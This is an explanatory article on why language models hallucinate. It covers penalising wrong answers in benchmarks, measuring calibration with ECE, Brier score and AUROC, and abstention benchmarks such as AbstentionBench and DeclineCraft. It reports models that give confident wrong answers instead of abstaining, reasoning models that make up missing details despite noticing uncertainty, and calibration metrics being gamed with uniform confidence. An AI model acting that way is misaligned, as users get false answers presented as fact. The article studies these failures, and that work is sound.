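When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered accuracy for all four models. The check only replaces answers with abstentions, so it can't raise accuracy, and it lowers accuracy whenever it withholds a right answer. For GPT-5, it removed about 7 points of right answers and 30 points of wrong ones. Most users would probably accept that exchange, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only the 7-point loss.

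The researchers then used open rubrics, meaning that they told each model how they would score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The check now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The check improves the net scores in the second column even though nobody had told the models about a penalty, so penalising mistakes is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the scoring rule as well lets one system do well under several rules, by guessing when mistakes carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, a developer has to choose between doing well on accuracy and doing well on net score.

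Abstaining makes no sense when the penalty is zero, so for that case the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of 1 or 2 points in that column come from having a second attempt to choose from. The consistency check also takes three calls to the model, where an ordinary answer takes one, and none of these scores reflect the extra calls.

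Stating the rule helped even without the check. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, because it had been declining about a third of the questions. All four models also abstained more as the threshold rose. But at L = 3 and L = 9, every one of them scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have done better. They were still answering too many questions where their chance of being right was below the threshold.

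### Do models follow a stated penalty?

In other experiments, models rarely abstained even when told the scoring rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should be 99% sure before it answers. One that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question.

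Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam and two easier benchmarks, raising the penalty for wrong answers as far as 100 had almost no effect on either the models' stated confidence or their decisions to answer. The researchers then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. At high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models they listed for Humanity's Last Exam. They take this as a sign that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, all ten scores were still negative, and discarding every answer would have raised them to zero, so some of the improvement comes just from answering less.

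These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models abstained more at higher thresholds. This may be partly because Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their instructions, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty and left the model to work out how sure it should be. An earlier experiment, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), is consistent with this explanation. Its prompts gave the points for right, wrong and refused answers to multiple-choice questions, in settings that ranged from losing 8 points for a wrong answer and gaining 1 for a right one to losing 1 and gaining 8. According to a later summary by Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models refused more as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would maximise their score. They chose better when deciding whether to answer was a separate step from answering.

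Stating the threshold isn't always enough, however. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, when under the rule it should have risen.

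A model that abstains a lot may therefore be responding to the phrase "I abstain" rather than to the threshold. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to vary the threshold and see whether the answers change. Moon's results come from models much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't contradict the Nature experiment, but they show that a single abstention rate could easily mislead.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. Changing the wording can't remove this limit. A model that is 95% sure of a false date will give it at L = 9 and lose 9 points. For now, open rubrics look more useful for testing models than for instructing them to be reliable. Developers who adopted the test would have a reason to train for it, and Mohamadi and colleagues got models to abstain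 selectively by putting the penalty into the training reward.

### Where the guesses come from

Accuracy scoring may explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue separately that false statements arise in pretraining, before any answers are scored. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true from false. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting an equal mix of true and false statements, minus some correction terms. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't sort them unless it has seen them. For these facts, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The share seen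 once matters because it can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

The theorem applies even if every sentence in the training text is true. But it assumes that the model is calibrated in a limited sense, which pretraining encourages and later training can undo, so it doesn't show that finished products must hallucinate. The preprint from OpenAI gives the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also doesn't explain some hallucinations. Models have often invented references, even though most books and articles appear in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

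### How much the argument explains

The basic idea is decades old, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observed soon after the preprint appeared. Besides Chow's rule, precedents include exams with negative marking, such as the Indian JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and claim two additions. The first is to state the penalty in the question, although they credit earlier work on "risk-informing" prompts with doing so first. The second is to change the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. The idea's age doesn't count against it and, if anything, makes the result of the benchmark review more surprising.

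How far developers train towards these scores is less clear, because the proof shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. GPT-5-mini is a reason to doubt that the incentive is strong. OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and scored below its predecessor on accuracy, at a time when the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar considers a broader version of this objection the strongest one, namely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining by training them for honesty, without any reform of benchmarks.

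In reply, Ravikumar cites a study in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average, though this figure is based on only two pairs of models. Ravikumar also conjectures that honesty training helps when a model detects its uncertainty, but not when it is confident in a wrong answer. As a test of this conjecture, Ravikumar would stop calling benchmark reform a prerequisite if a developer got the error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark without any change to scoring.

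The evidence best fits a moderate version of the claim, in which accuracy scoring pushes developers towards models that guess, but those who care about the problem can resist if they accept a lower score. In the consistency experiment, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points. A drop of that size could easily matter to companies in close competition, but the experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected a safeguard because of it.

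Another objection is that people rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is unlikely to add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model might pass every open-rubric test and still not treat this question as more serious than one about a film. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They suggest that such tests could measure whether a model can judge the seriousness of an error for itself, if people can first agree on suitable scores. A company that builds a medical product could also write a threshold into the model's standing instructions so that users wouldn't have to state one, but this would work only if the model follows thresholds.

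Somebody still has to choose the penalty, L, and the choice affects which model wins. Ravikumar rescored older SimpleQA results for eight models. OpenAI's o1-preview came first at L = 1 but fifth at L = 2, where Claude 3 Sonnet won. Claude 3 Sonnet had answered only a quarter of the questions and got 5.7% of the total right. All eight models scored below zero under both rules. A heavy penalty can therefore put a model that answers few questions at the top. That is reasonable if mistakes are harmful enough to justify the penalty, but readers learn little about what the model can do. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores across a range of thresholds so that readers can use the one that suits them.

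Companies may also be reluctant to change. The Algorithmic Bridge asks how anyone could persuade competing firms to adopt a scoring method that draws attention to their products' flaws. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 for its use of net score, and the independent index AA-Omniscience also deducts points for wrong answers. A developer whose models are good at declining to answer when unsure stands to gain from such rankings. But if customers prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, companies will have a commercial reason to supply confident answers whatever the benchmarks reward.

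A reader commenting below the same article dismisses the preprint as an excuse to blame the tests for the technology's failings. OpenAI does have an interest in that explanation, but the arithmetic is correct. The company has published its models' results on several of the benchmarks in the review, and it could report wrong answers and abstentions alongside them without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

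## Calibration and how it is measured

A system told to answer only when it is more than 75% sure needs a reliable idea of how sure it is. Calibration is the usual test, and the standard way to explain it comes from weather forecasting. Kalai and colleagues start with a very weak version, which asks only whether a forecaster's average prediction matches the share of days with rain. A forecaster who says 90% before every dry day and 10% before every wet one would pass, provided there were equal numbers of each. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid set a stricter test. Of the days with a 30% forecast, about 30% should be wet, and the same should hold for every other number the forecaster uses. For a system that answers questions, the condition is

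P(right | stated confidence = c) = c, for every c

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be inaccurate. One that gets 20% of questions right and reports 20% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, while one that gets 95% right and always reports certainty is not. A calibrated system may also lack discrimination, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence after every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which answers to check. Hedged wording doesn't establish either property, because a system that begins every answer with "I think" sounds modest whether or not it can identify its likely mistakes.

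### Three measures on ten answers

The hypothetical system below answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gets six right, but its average confidence is 70%, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points overall.

| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 35% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
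| Squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1225 | 0.3025 | 0.4225 | 0.0625 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with success in groups, because a single answer is simply right or wrong. The evaluator sorts the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

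ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 4 | 92.5% | 75% | 17.5 points |
| 60–80% | 3 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 5 points |
| 40–60% | 1 | 55% | 0% | 55 points |
| 20–40% | 2 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

With these bins, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18, where 0 is perfect.

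The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (q − a)²

The squared errors in the first table add up to 2.465, so the Brier score is about 0.247. As before, a lower score is better. The mistake made at 95% confidence accounts for more than a third of the total.

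AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 14 pairs and three pairs are ties, the AUROC is 15.5 / 24, or about 0.65. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

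Now keep the same ten answers but mark each one "60% sure".

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.18 | 0.247 | 0.65 |
| "60% sure" every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The uniform labels score better on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score. But a user with time to check three answers does better with the original confidences. Checking the three answers with the lowest confidence would catch two of the four mistakes, whereas checking three at random would catch 1.2 on average.

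Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, the maximum, even though its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. A developer who notices the pattern can have the product show 98% as "probably wrong". If the model assigned the same confidence to every answer, relabelling could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

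### Why the Brier score is proper and calibration error is not

Suppose a model believes its answer has a probability p of being right, but reports q. Its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change p(1 − p) by reporting a different q. The other term is zero only if q = p, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, without squaring it, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for 100%, so the model would get a lower penalty by exaggerating its confidence.

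*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) builds the Brier score into a training reward and lists the logarithmic and spherical scores as other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score is also the basis of pretraining loss, which helps to explain why a model fresh from pretraining tends to be calibrated about text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the model's more probable texts had too much probability in total, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce the loss, so training that minimises the loss should remove the mismatch. This argument concerns the probabilities of whole texts, though, and doesn't guarantee that a model will state sensible percentages when asked.

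ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and its value depends on how the answers are binned. For the ten answers above it is 0.10 with a single bin, 0.18 with five equal bins and 0.33 with ten. Wide bins let overconfidence in one answer cancel underconfidence in another. Narrow bins can overstate miscalibration, because many hold a single answer. An answer given at 65% that is alone in its bin shows a gap of 35 points if it is right and 65 if it is wrong, however well calibrated the system is. A sample of ten answers exaggerates the problem, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because of it, even with 200 questions.

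A developer can also game ECE by measuring how often a model is right on a test and having it state that figure as its confidence every time. Something similar can happen by accident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values. Between an easier set of test problems and a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

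This result occurred even though the reward was proper. A proper reward gives honest reports the highest expected score, but it doesn't ensure that training will find them. A model in training learns only from the reports it tries, and before training, fewer than 5% of this model's answers came with a confidence below 50%.

The Brier score has its own drawback, since it mixes calibration with knowledge. A system that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that gives 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. A lower Brier score may therefore reflect only greater knowledge, and it is safest to read it alongside accuracy and AUROC.

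### Where a model's confidence comes from

All three measures assume the model's confidence is known, but evaluators can obtain it from a language model in several ways. They can read the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or interpret phrases such as "probably" in its answer. These methods can give different results for the same answer.

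Word probabilities exist for every answer, though companies often don't reveal them. Users want to know how likely an answer is to be correct, but word probabilities reflect how likely the text was, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but divide the probability between them. Reasoning models usually settle on an answer in their working, so the words of the final answer are nearly certain to follow, whether or not the working was sound.

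Most benchmarks use a model's stated confidence, because any model can give a number. But the model generates that number as text, and models tend to reuse a few values. Fan and colleagues found that three trained models' reports were only as varied as a set of fewer than ten equally common values, and that right and wrong answers often received the same value.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model with RLVR to answer questions that require combining several passages of text, some of which they had removed. The model got 63% right. They then measured its confidence in those answers in four ways, which can be compared directly.

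| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Simple classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Separate model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The stated number was useless for picking out mistakes. Its errors of 0.37 are what one would expect from a model that always reports near certainty and is wrong 37% of the time. The token probabilities were almost as overconfident, but they ranked answers better than anything else in the table, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the stated number lacked. A developer who looked only at ECE would have discarded the token probabilities and might have kept the internal classifier, which barely beat chance at telling right answers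 from wrong.

People read a model's confidence in its phrases, which are the hardest expressions of confidence to score. Linguists have studied such phrases since at least 1973, when George Lakoff described hedges as words that make a statement's boundaries more or less fuzzy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that "I think" and "probably" depend heavily on context, and that models' use of them does not reliably match their internal confidence.

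Yona and co-authors proposed a way to measure the mismatch in 2024. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) sets out the method:

1. Ask the model the same question repeatedly. The less its answers contradict each other, the higher its internal confidence.
2. Have a language model judge how likely a statement sounds from its wording alone. This is the statement's decisiveness.
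3. Subtract the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence from 1, and average the results so that every level of confidence counts equally.

A perfect match scores 1. The 2026 paper reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and calls the link between internal confidence and hedging weak. If internal confidence is spread evenly over the whole range, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, while one that gives every answer the same middling hedge scores 0.75, which is higher than leading models typically score. This measure, too, can therefore reward a model for expressing the same confidence in every answer.

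The method compares a model's words with its own uncertainty, not with the truth, so a model that firmly gives the same false date on every attempt is expressing its confidence faithfully. Calibration concerns whether hedges match the truth, and the findings there are similar. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default and do better after explicit prompting or further training. It had to define each hedge's meaning as the average of several people's readings, although readers disagree considerably. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) starts from the model's confidence, estimated from repeated answers, and then attaches a matching phrase.

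### Calibration error is not a hallucination rate

Low calibration error doesn't show that a model rarely makes things up, as Kalai and colleagues' two extreme models, mentioned earlier, illustrate. The first is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which gives it a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. The second is always right but also states 0% confidence, so it gets the worst possible score on both. Replacing ECE with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score therefore doesn't help, because both score the model's stated confidence rather than its answers. AUROC can't be calculated for either model, since neither has both right and wrong answers to compare.

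The first model arguably isn't hallucinating if the user sees its answer labelled "0% sure", because the answer is then hardly presented as fact. In a benchmark the evaluator asks for the number, but somebody who types the same question into a chatbot usually gets a plain sentence with no percentage. Kalai and colleagues add that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and that withholding such answers will often be better than showing them with one.

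Calibration error is more informative about hallucination when combined with accuracy. A model that gets fewer than 10% of questions right and has a calibration error above 80% must be stating high confidence in many wrong answers. But counting false answers is a simpler way to find out how often users receive them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts them for factual questions that the model answers from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

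### How current models score

When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. In mid-2025 most models' calibration errors were still above 70%, but the figures have since improved a good deal. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in December 2026, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39. The second gets 46.5% right with an error of 20, the lowest on the list, and the third has almost the same accuracy as the second but an error of 51. Scale Labs stresses calibration error but ranks the models by accuracy.

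The leaderboard's errors differ from ECE because it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, so its figures are always equal to or higher than an ECE from the same bins. The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. Contributors could submit a question without multiple-choice options only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the questions it answers at 90% confidence, and a benchmark made entirely of that tenth would show an error of 90 points. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, which may explain some of the improvement. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models look overconfident. According to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only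 chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, avoids that filter. One of its authors wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*) and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and stated their confidence. Five of them had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, which is what a system would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

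| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | below 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Random guessing at "25%" | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not the highest | 0.367 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, and give that place to Claude Opus 4.6. With both scores at 0.103, this is close to a tie. The human result is more suggestive. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, almost matched the best models' Brier scores with a much lower accuracy than Gemini's. That points to good judgement about which answers to trust, but it is only one person.

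Claude Opus 4.6's results also show how much calibration depends on the questions. The model had the best score on ConfidenceBench, where it tended to be slightly underconfident, but the wiki article on Humanity's Last Exam lists it with a calibration error of 46 in February 2026. A developer who quotes one good figure has therefore shown little about how well calibrated a model will be on other questions. Anthropic has since superseded Opus 4.6.

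### What an average can hide

A system can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated on the subject a user cares about. For example, it might answer 100 legal questions and 100 medical ones, always at 80% confidence, and get 95 of the legal questions right but only 65 of the medical ones. Its ECE would be zero, but users who go by the stated confidence would trust its legal answers 15 percentage points too little and its medical answers 15 points too much. The same could happen between languages, or between common and rare diseases.

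There is evidence of this in real models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones. The trade publication ActuIA reports a similar pattern in LifeEval, a preregistered test of GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3, where overconfidence grew with difficulty. Those are older models, but Qwen3-8B's confidence also hardly changed between easy and hard maths problems.

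Average calibration error can also hide differences between confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. It judged none of them well calibrated. The lowest average errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to skip checking, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. Although GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same average error, only GPT-5.2's highest rating is a good reason to accept an answer unchecked.

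Calibration can be reported separately for each topic, group of users and level of confidence, provided each category has enough answers. With 20 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, even in a perfectly calibrated system. With 2,000 answers, the gap would be about 0.7 points. Twenty topics with ten confidence levels each make 200 categories, so a thorough check could require hundreds of thousands of marked answers, and nobody can list every category in advance. A hospital, however, can limit its tests to the kinds of question its staff ask and concentrate on the answers given with high confidence.

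## When a system should decline to answer

A hospital that knows how far to trust a system's confidence still has to decide what should happen when that confidence is low. One option is for the system to abstain, which means declining to answer because it is too unsure. Several other responses resemble abstention, and evaluators disagree about which of them count. Suppose somebody asks when a local bridge opened and the system isn't certain. It could reply with:

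- an abstention ("I don't know when it opened")
- a hedged answer ("Probably 1932, but I'm not sure")
- a partial answer ("Some time in the 1930s")
- a clarifying question ("Do you mean the road bridge or the railway bridge?")

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstention, which depends on whether the model knows enough, from safety refusal, which depends on whether the request is harmful. A system that won't explain how to bring down a bridge may know exactly how to do it. An evaluator who counts abstentions and safety refusals together will give a system credit for knowing its limits when it is only avoiding sensitive subjects.

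Scores also depend on where a benchmark draws the line between abstaining and attempting an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering, including caveats and partial answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) treats a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer at all. "Probably 1932, but I'm not sure" could therefore be an abstention on the first benchmark and an attempt on the second.

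### Four kinds of question

The best response depends on why the system can't answer.

| Problem | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The birthday of a little-known person | Say so, or look it up |
| Nobody knows | Who will win the 2050 World Cup | Say that nobody knows yet |
| The premise is false | The year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity | Correct the premise |
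| A detail is missing | How much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kg | Ask what the dog weighs |

Only the birthday question fits the definition of abstention neatly. For the World Cup question, the system should be confident that nobody can know who will win. A bare "I don't know" leaves that out and might send the user searching for an answer that doesn't exist. The Einstein question has no correct answer, because his prize was for work on the photoelectric effect. A system that has this information should tell the user, since declining to answer would leave the mistake in place.

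The dog question comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. The owner can supply the missing weight in seconds, so a clarifying question is much more useful than a refusal. The system could also give a partial answer, 5 mg multiplied by the dog's weight in kilograms. If a program submitted the question, there may be nobody to reply, and the system would then have to report that the weight is missing and stop.

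Kirichenko and colleagues sort unanswerable questions into six kinds, which overlap and don't cover everything. Two match the table directly: questions whose answer is unknown and questions with a false premise. They divide missing details into gaps in the background information and unclear user intentions. The other two kinds are stale questions, about events after the model's training, and subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal viewpoint or experience. For a subjective question, describing the main views will usually help more than giving a verdict or abstaining.

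A false premise is easy to confuse with an unfamiliar one. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the right answer is 4). Gemma 4 31B replied that it would need to know whether the item exists. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, replied that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would provide 0 points.

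Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no evidence that the item didn't exist. A player holding the armour would notice the mistake, but an AI agent acting on the reply might not. A system should correct a premise only when it has a reason to think it false. Never having heard of something is a weak reason, because it may have appeared after training ended.

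### Answering only the most confident share

When a model may lack a fact it needs, a developer can use selective prediction to control how often it abstains. The system ranks its answers by confidence, gives those ranked highest and withholds the rest. The developer plots the error rate among the answers given against coverage, the share of questions answered.

The ten answers used earlier to explain calibration, six right and four wrong, also illustrate this. The last column shows the results if the system had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

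| Lowest confidence allowed | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 6 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 35% | 90% | 6 | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 55% | 80% | 5 | 3 | 38% | 25% |
| 65% | 70% | 5 | 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 75% | 60% | 4 | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 85% | 40% | 3 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 95% | 30% | 2 | 1 | 33% | 0% |

Withholding the six least confident answers lowers the error rate from 40% to 25%, but it also discards three of the six right answers. If the answers were ranked at random, the error rate would average 40% at any coverage. Withholding a seventh answer, which reduces coverage to 30%, raises the error rate again because one of the mistakes was made with 95% confidence. A curve from thousands of answers would be smoother, but confident mistakes would still keep the error rate above zero at low coverage.

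The curve depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence. Lowering every stated confidence by 20 percentage points would leave the error rates unchanged. So discrimination determines how good the available trade-offs are. Calibration helps in choosing one of them, because a rule such as "answer only above 75%" relies on the stated confidence being accurate.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, plot a similar curve for small models on AIME, a mathematics competition. They train models to abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong. Their most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while the share solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the original model attempted every problem, it solved about 21% of them and the cautious version about 18%. The cautious version would then have answered roughly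 27% of the problems and got a third of those wrong, compared with about four in five for the original. Users would still need to check its answers.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Selective prediction needs a confidence score for each answer, but models' ordinary replies usually don't include one. AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain in those replies. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They also made three new datasets from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones.

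A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply abstains. It was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample, so small differences between models may not mean much. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, but the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

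The study tested 20 models. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger versions of Llama abstained about as well as smaller ones. Reasoning models abstained 24% less well, on average, than the models they were built from. Ravikumar cited this finding, which is based on two pairs of models, in defence of benchmark reform. The decline also appeared in maths and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most.

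Two further tests support the same conclusion. Letting s1.1, one of the reasoning models, write more working before it answered raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The second test used Tülu 3, an open model with released versions from successive stages of training. Its abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as one would expect if rewarding correct answers teaches a model to answer every time.

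The models often detected the problem, and their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final replies, which tended to invent the missing information and give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues measured inside ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, how strongly each leaned towards answering before it produced any text. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

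### Newer tests of the same finding

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models from six families. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts. Part of this difference could reflect better answers to the answerable questions. But the reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though they needed no more than about the first quarter of it to identify what was missing.

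Tsvilodub and colleagues also analysed 83 people's responses to a sample of the questions. The people spotted unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Their task was easier in one respect, because they saw examples before choosing between two options, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to raise the problem in their own words, though their instructions included a warning that information might be missing.

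More recent commercial models show a similar pattern in at least one setting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models as robot planners on 6,069 image-instruction pairs and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

DeclineCraft offers a cleaner comparison because 13 of its models have a reasoning mode that could be switched on and off without changing anything else. When the models had no documents to consult, switching it on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased it in none. With documents, the effect varied from model to model. The lost abstentions most often turned into claims that the item didn't exist, which is still a mistake but a different one from making up an armour value. The finding changes if these premise denials count as abstentions.

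Access to documents affected abstention more than the reasoning mode did. Models correctly abstained on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without any documents, and on 56.4% when the system first fetched five passages from an older copy of the Minecraft wiki. The passages didn't contain the answer, but they seem to have helped the models detect that it was missing. Letting the models request up to two further searches reduced correct abstention to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered it from a passage about Magma Cubes.

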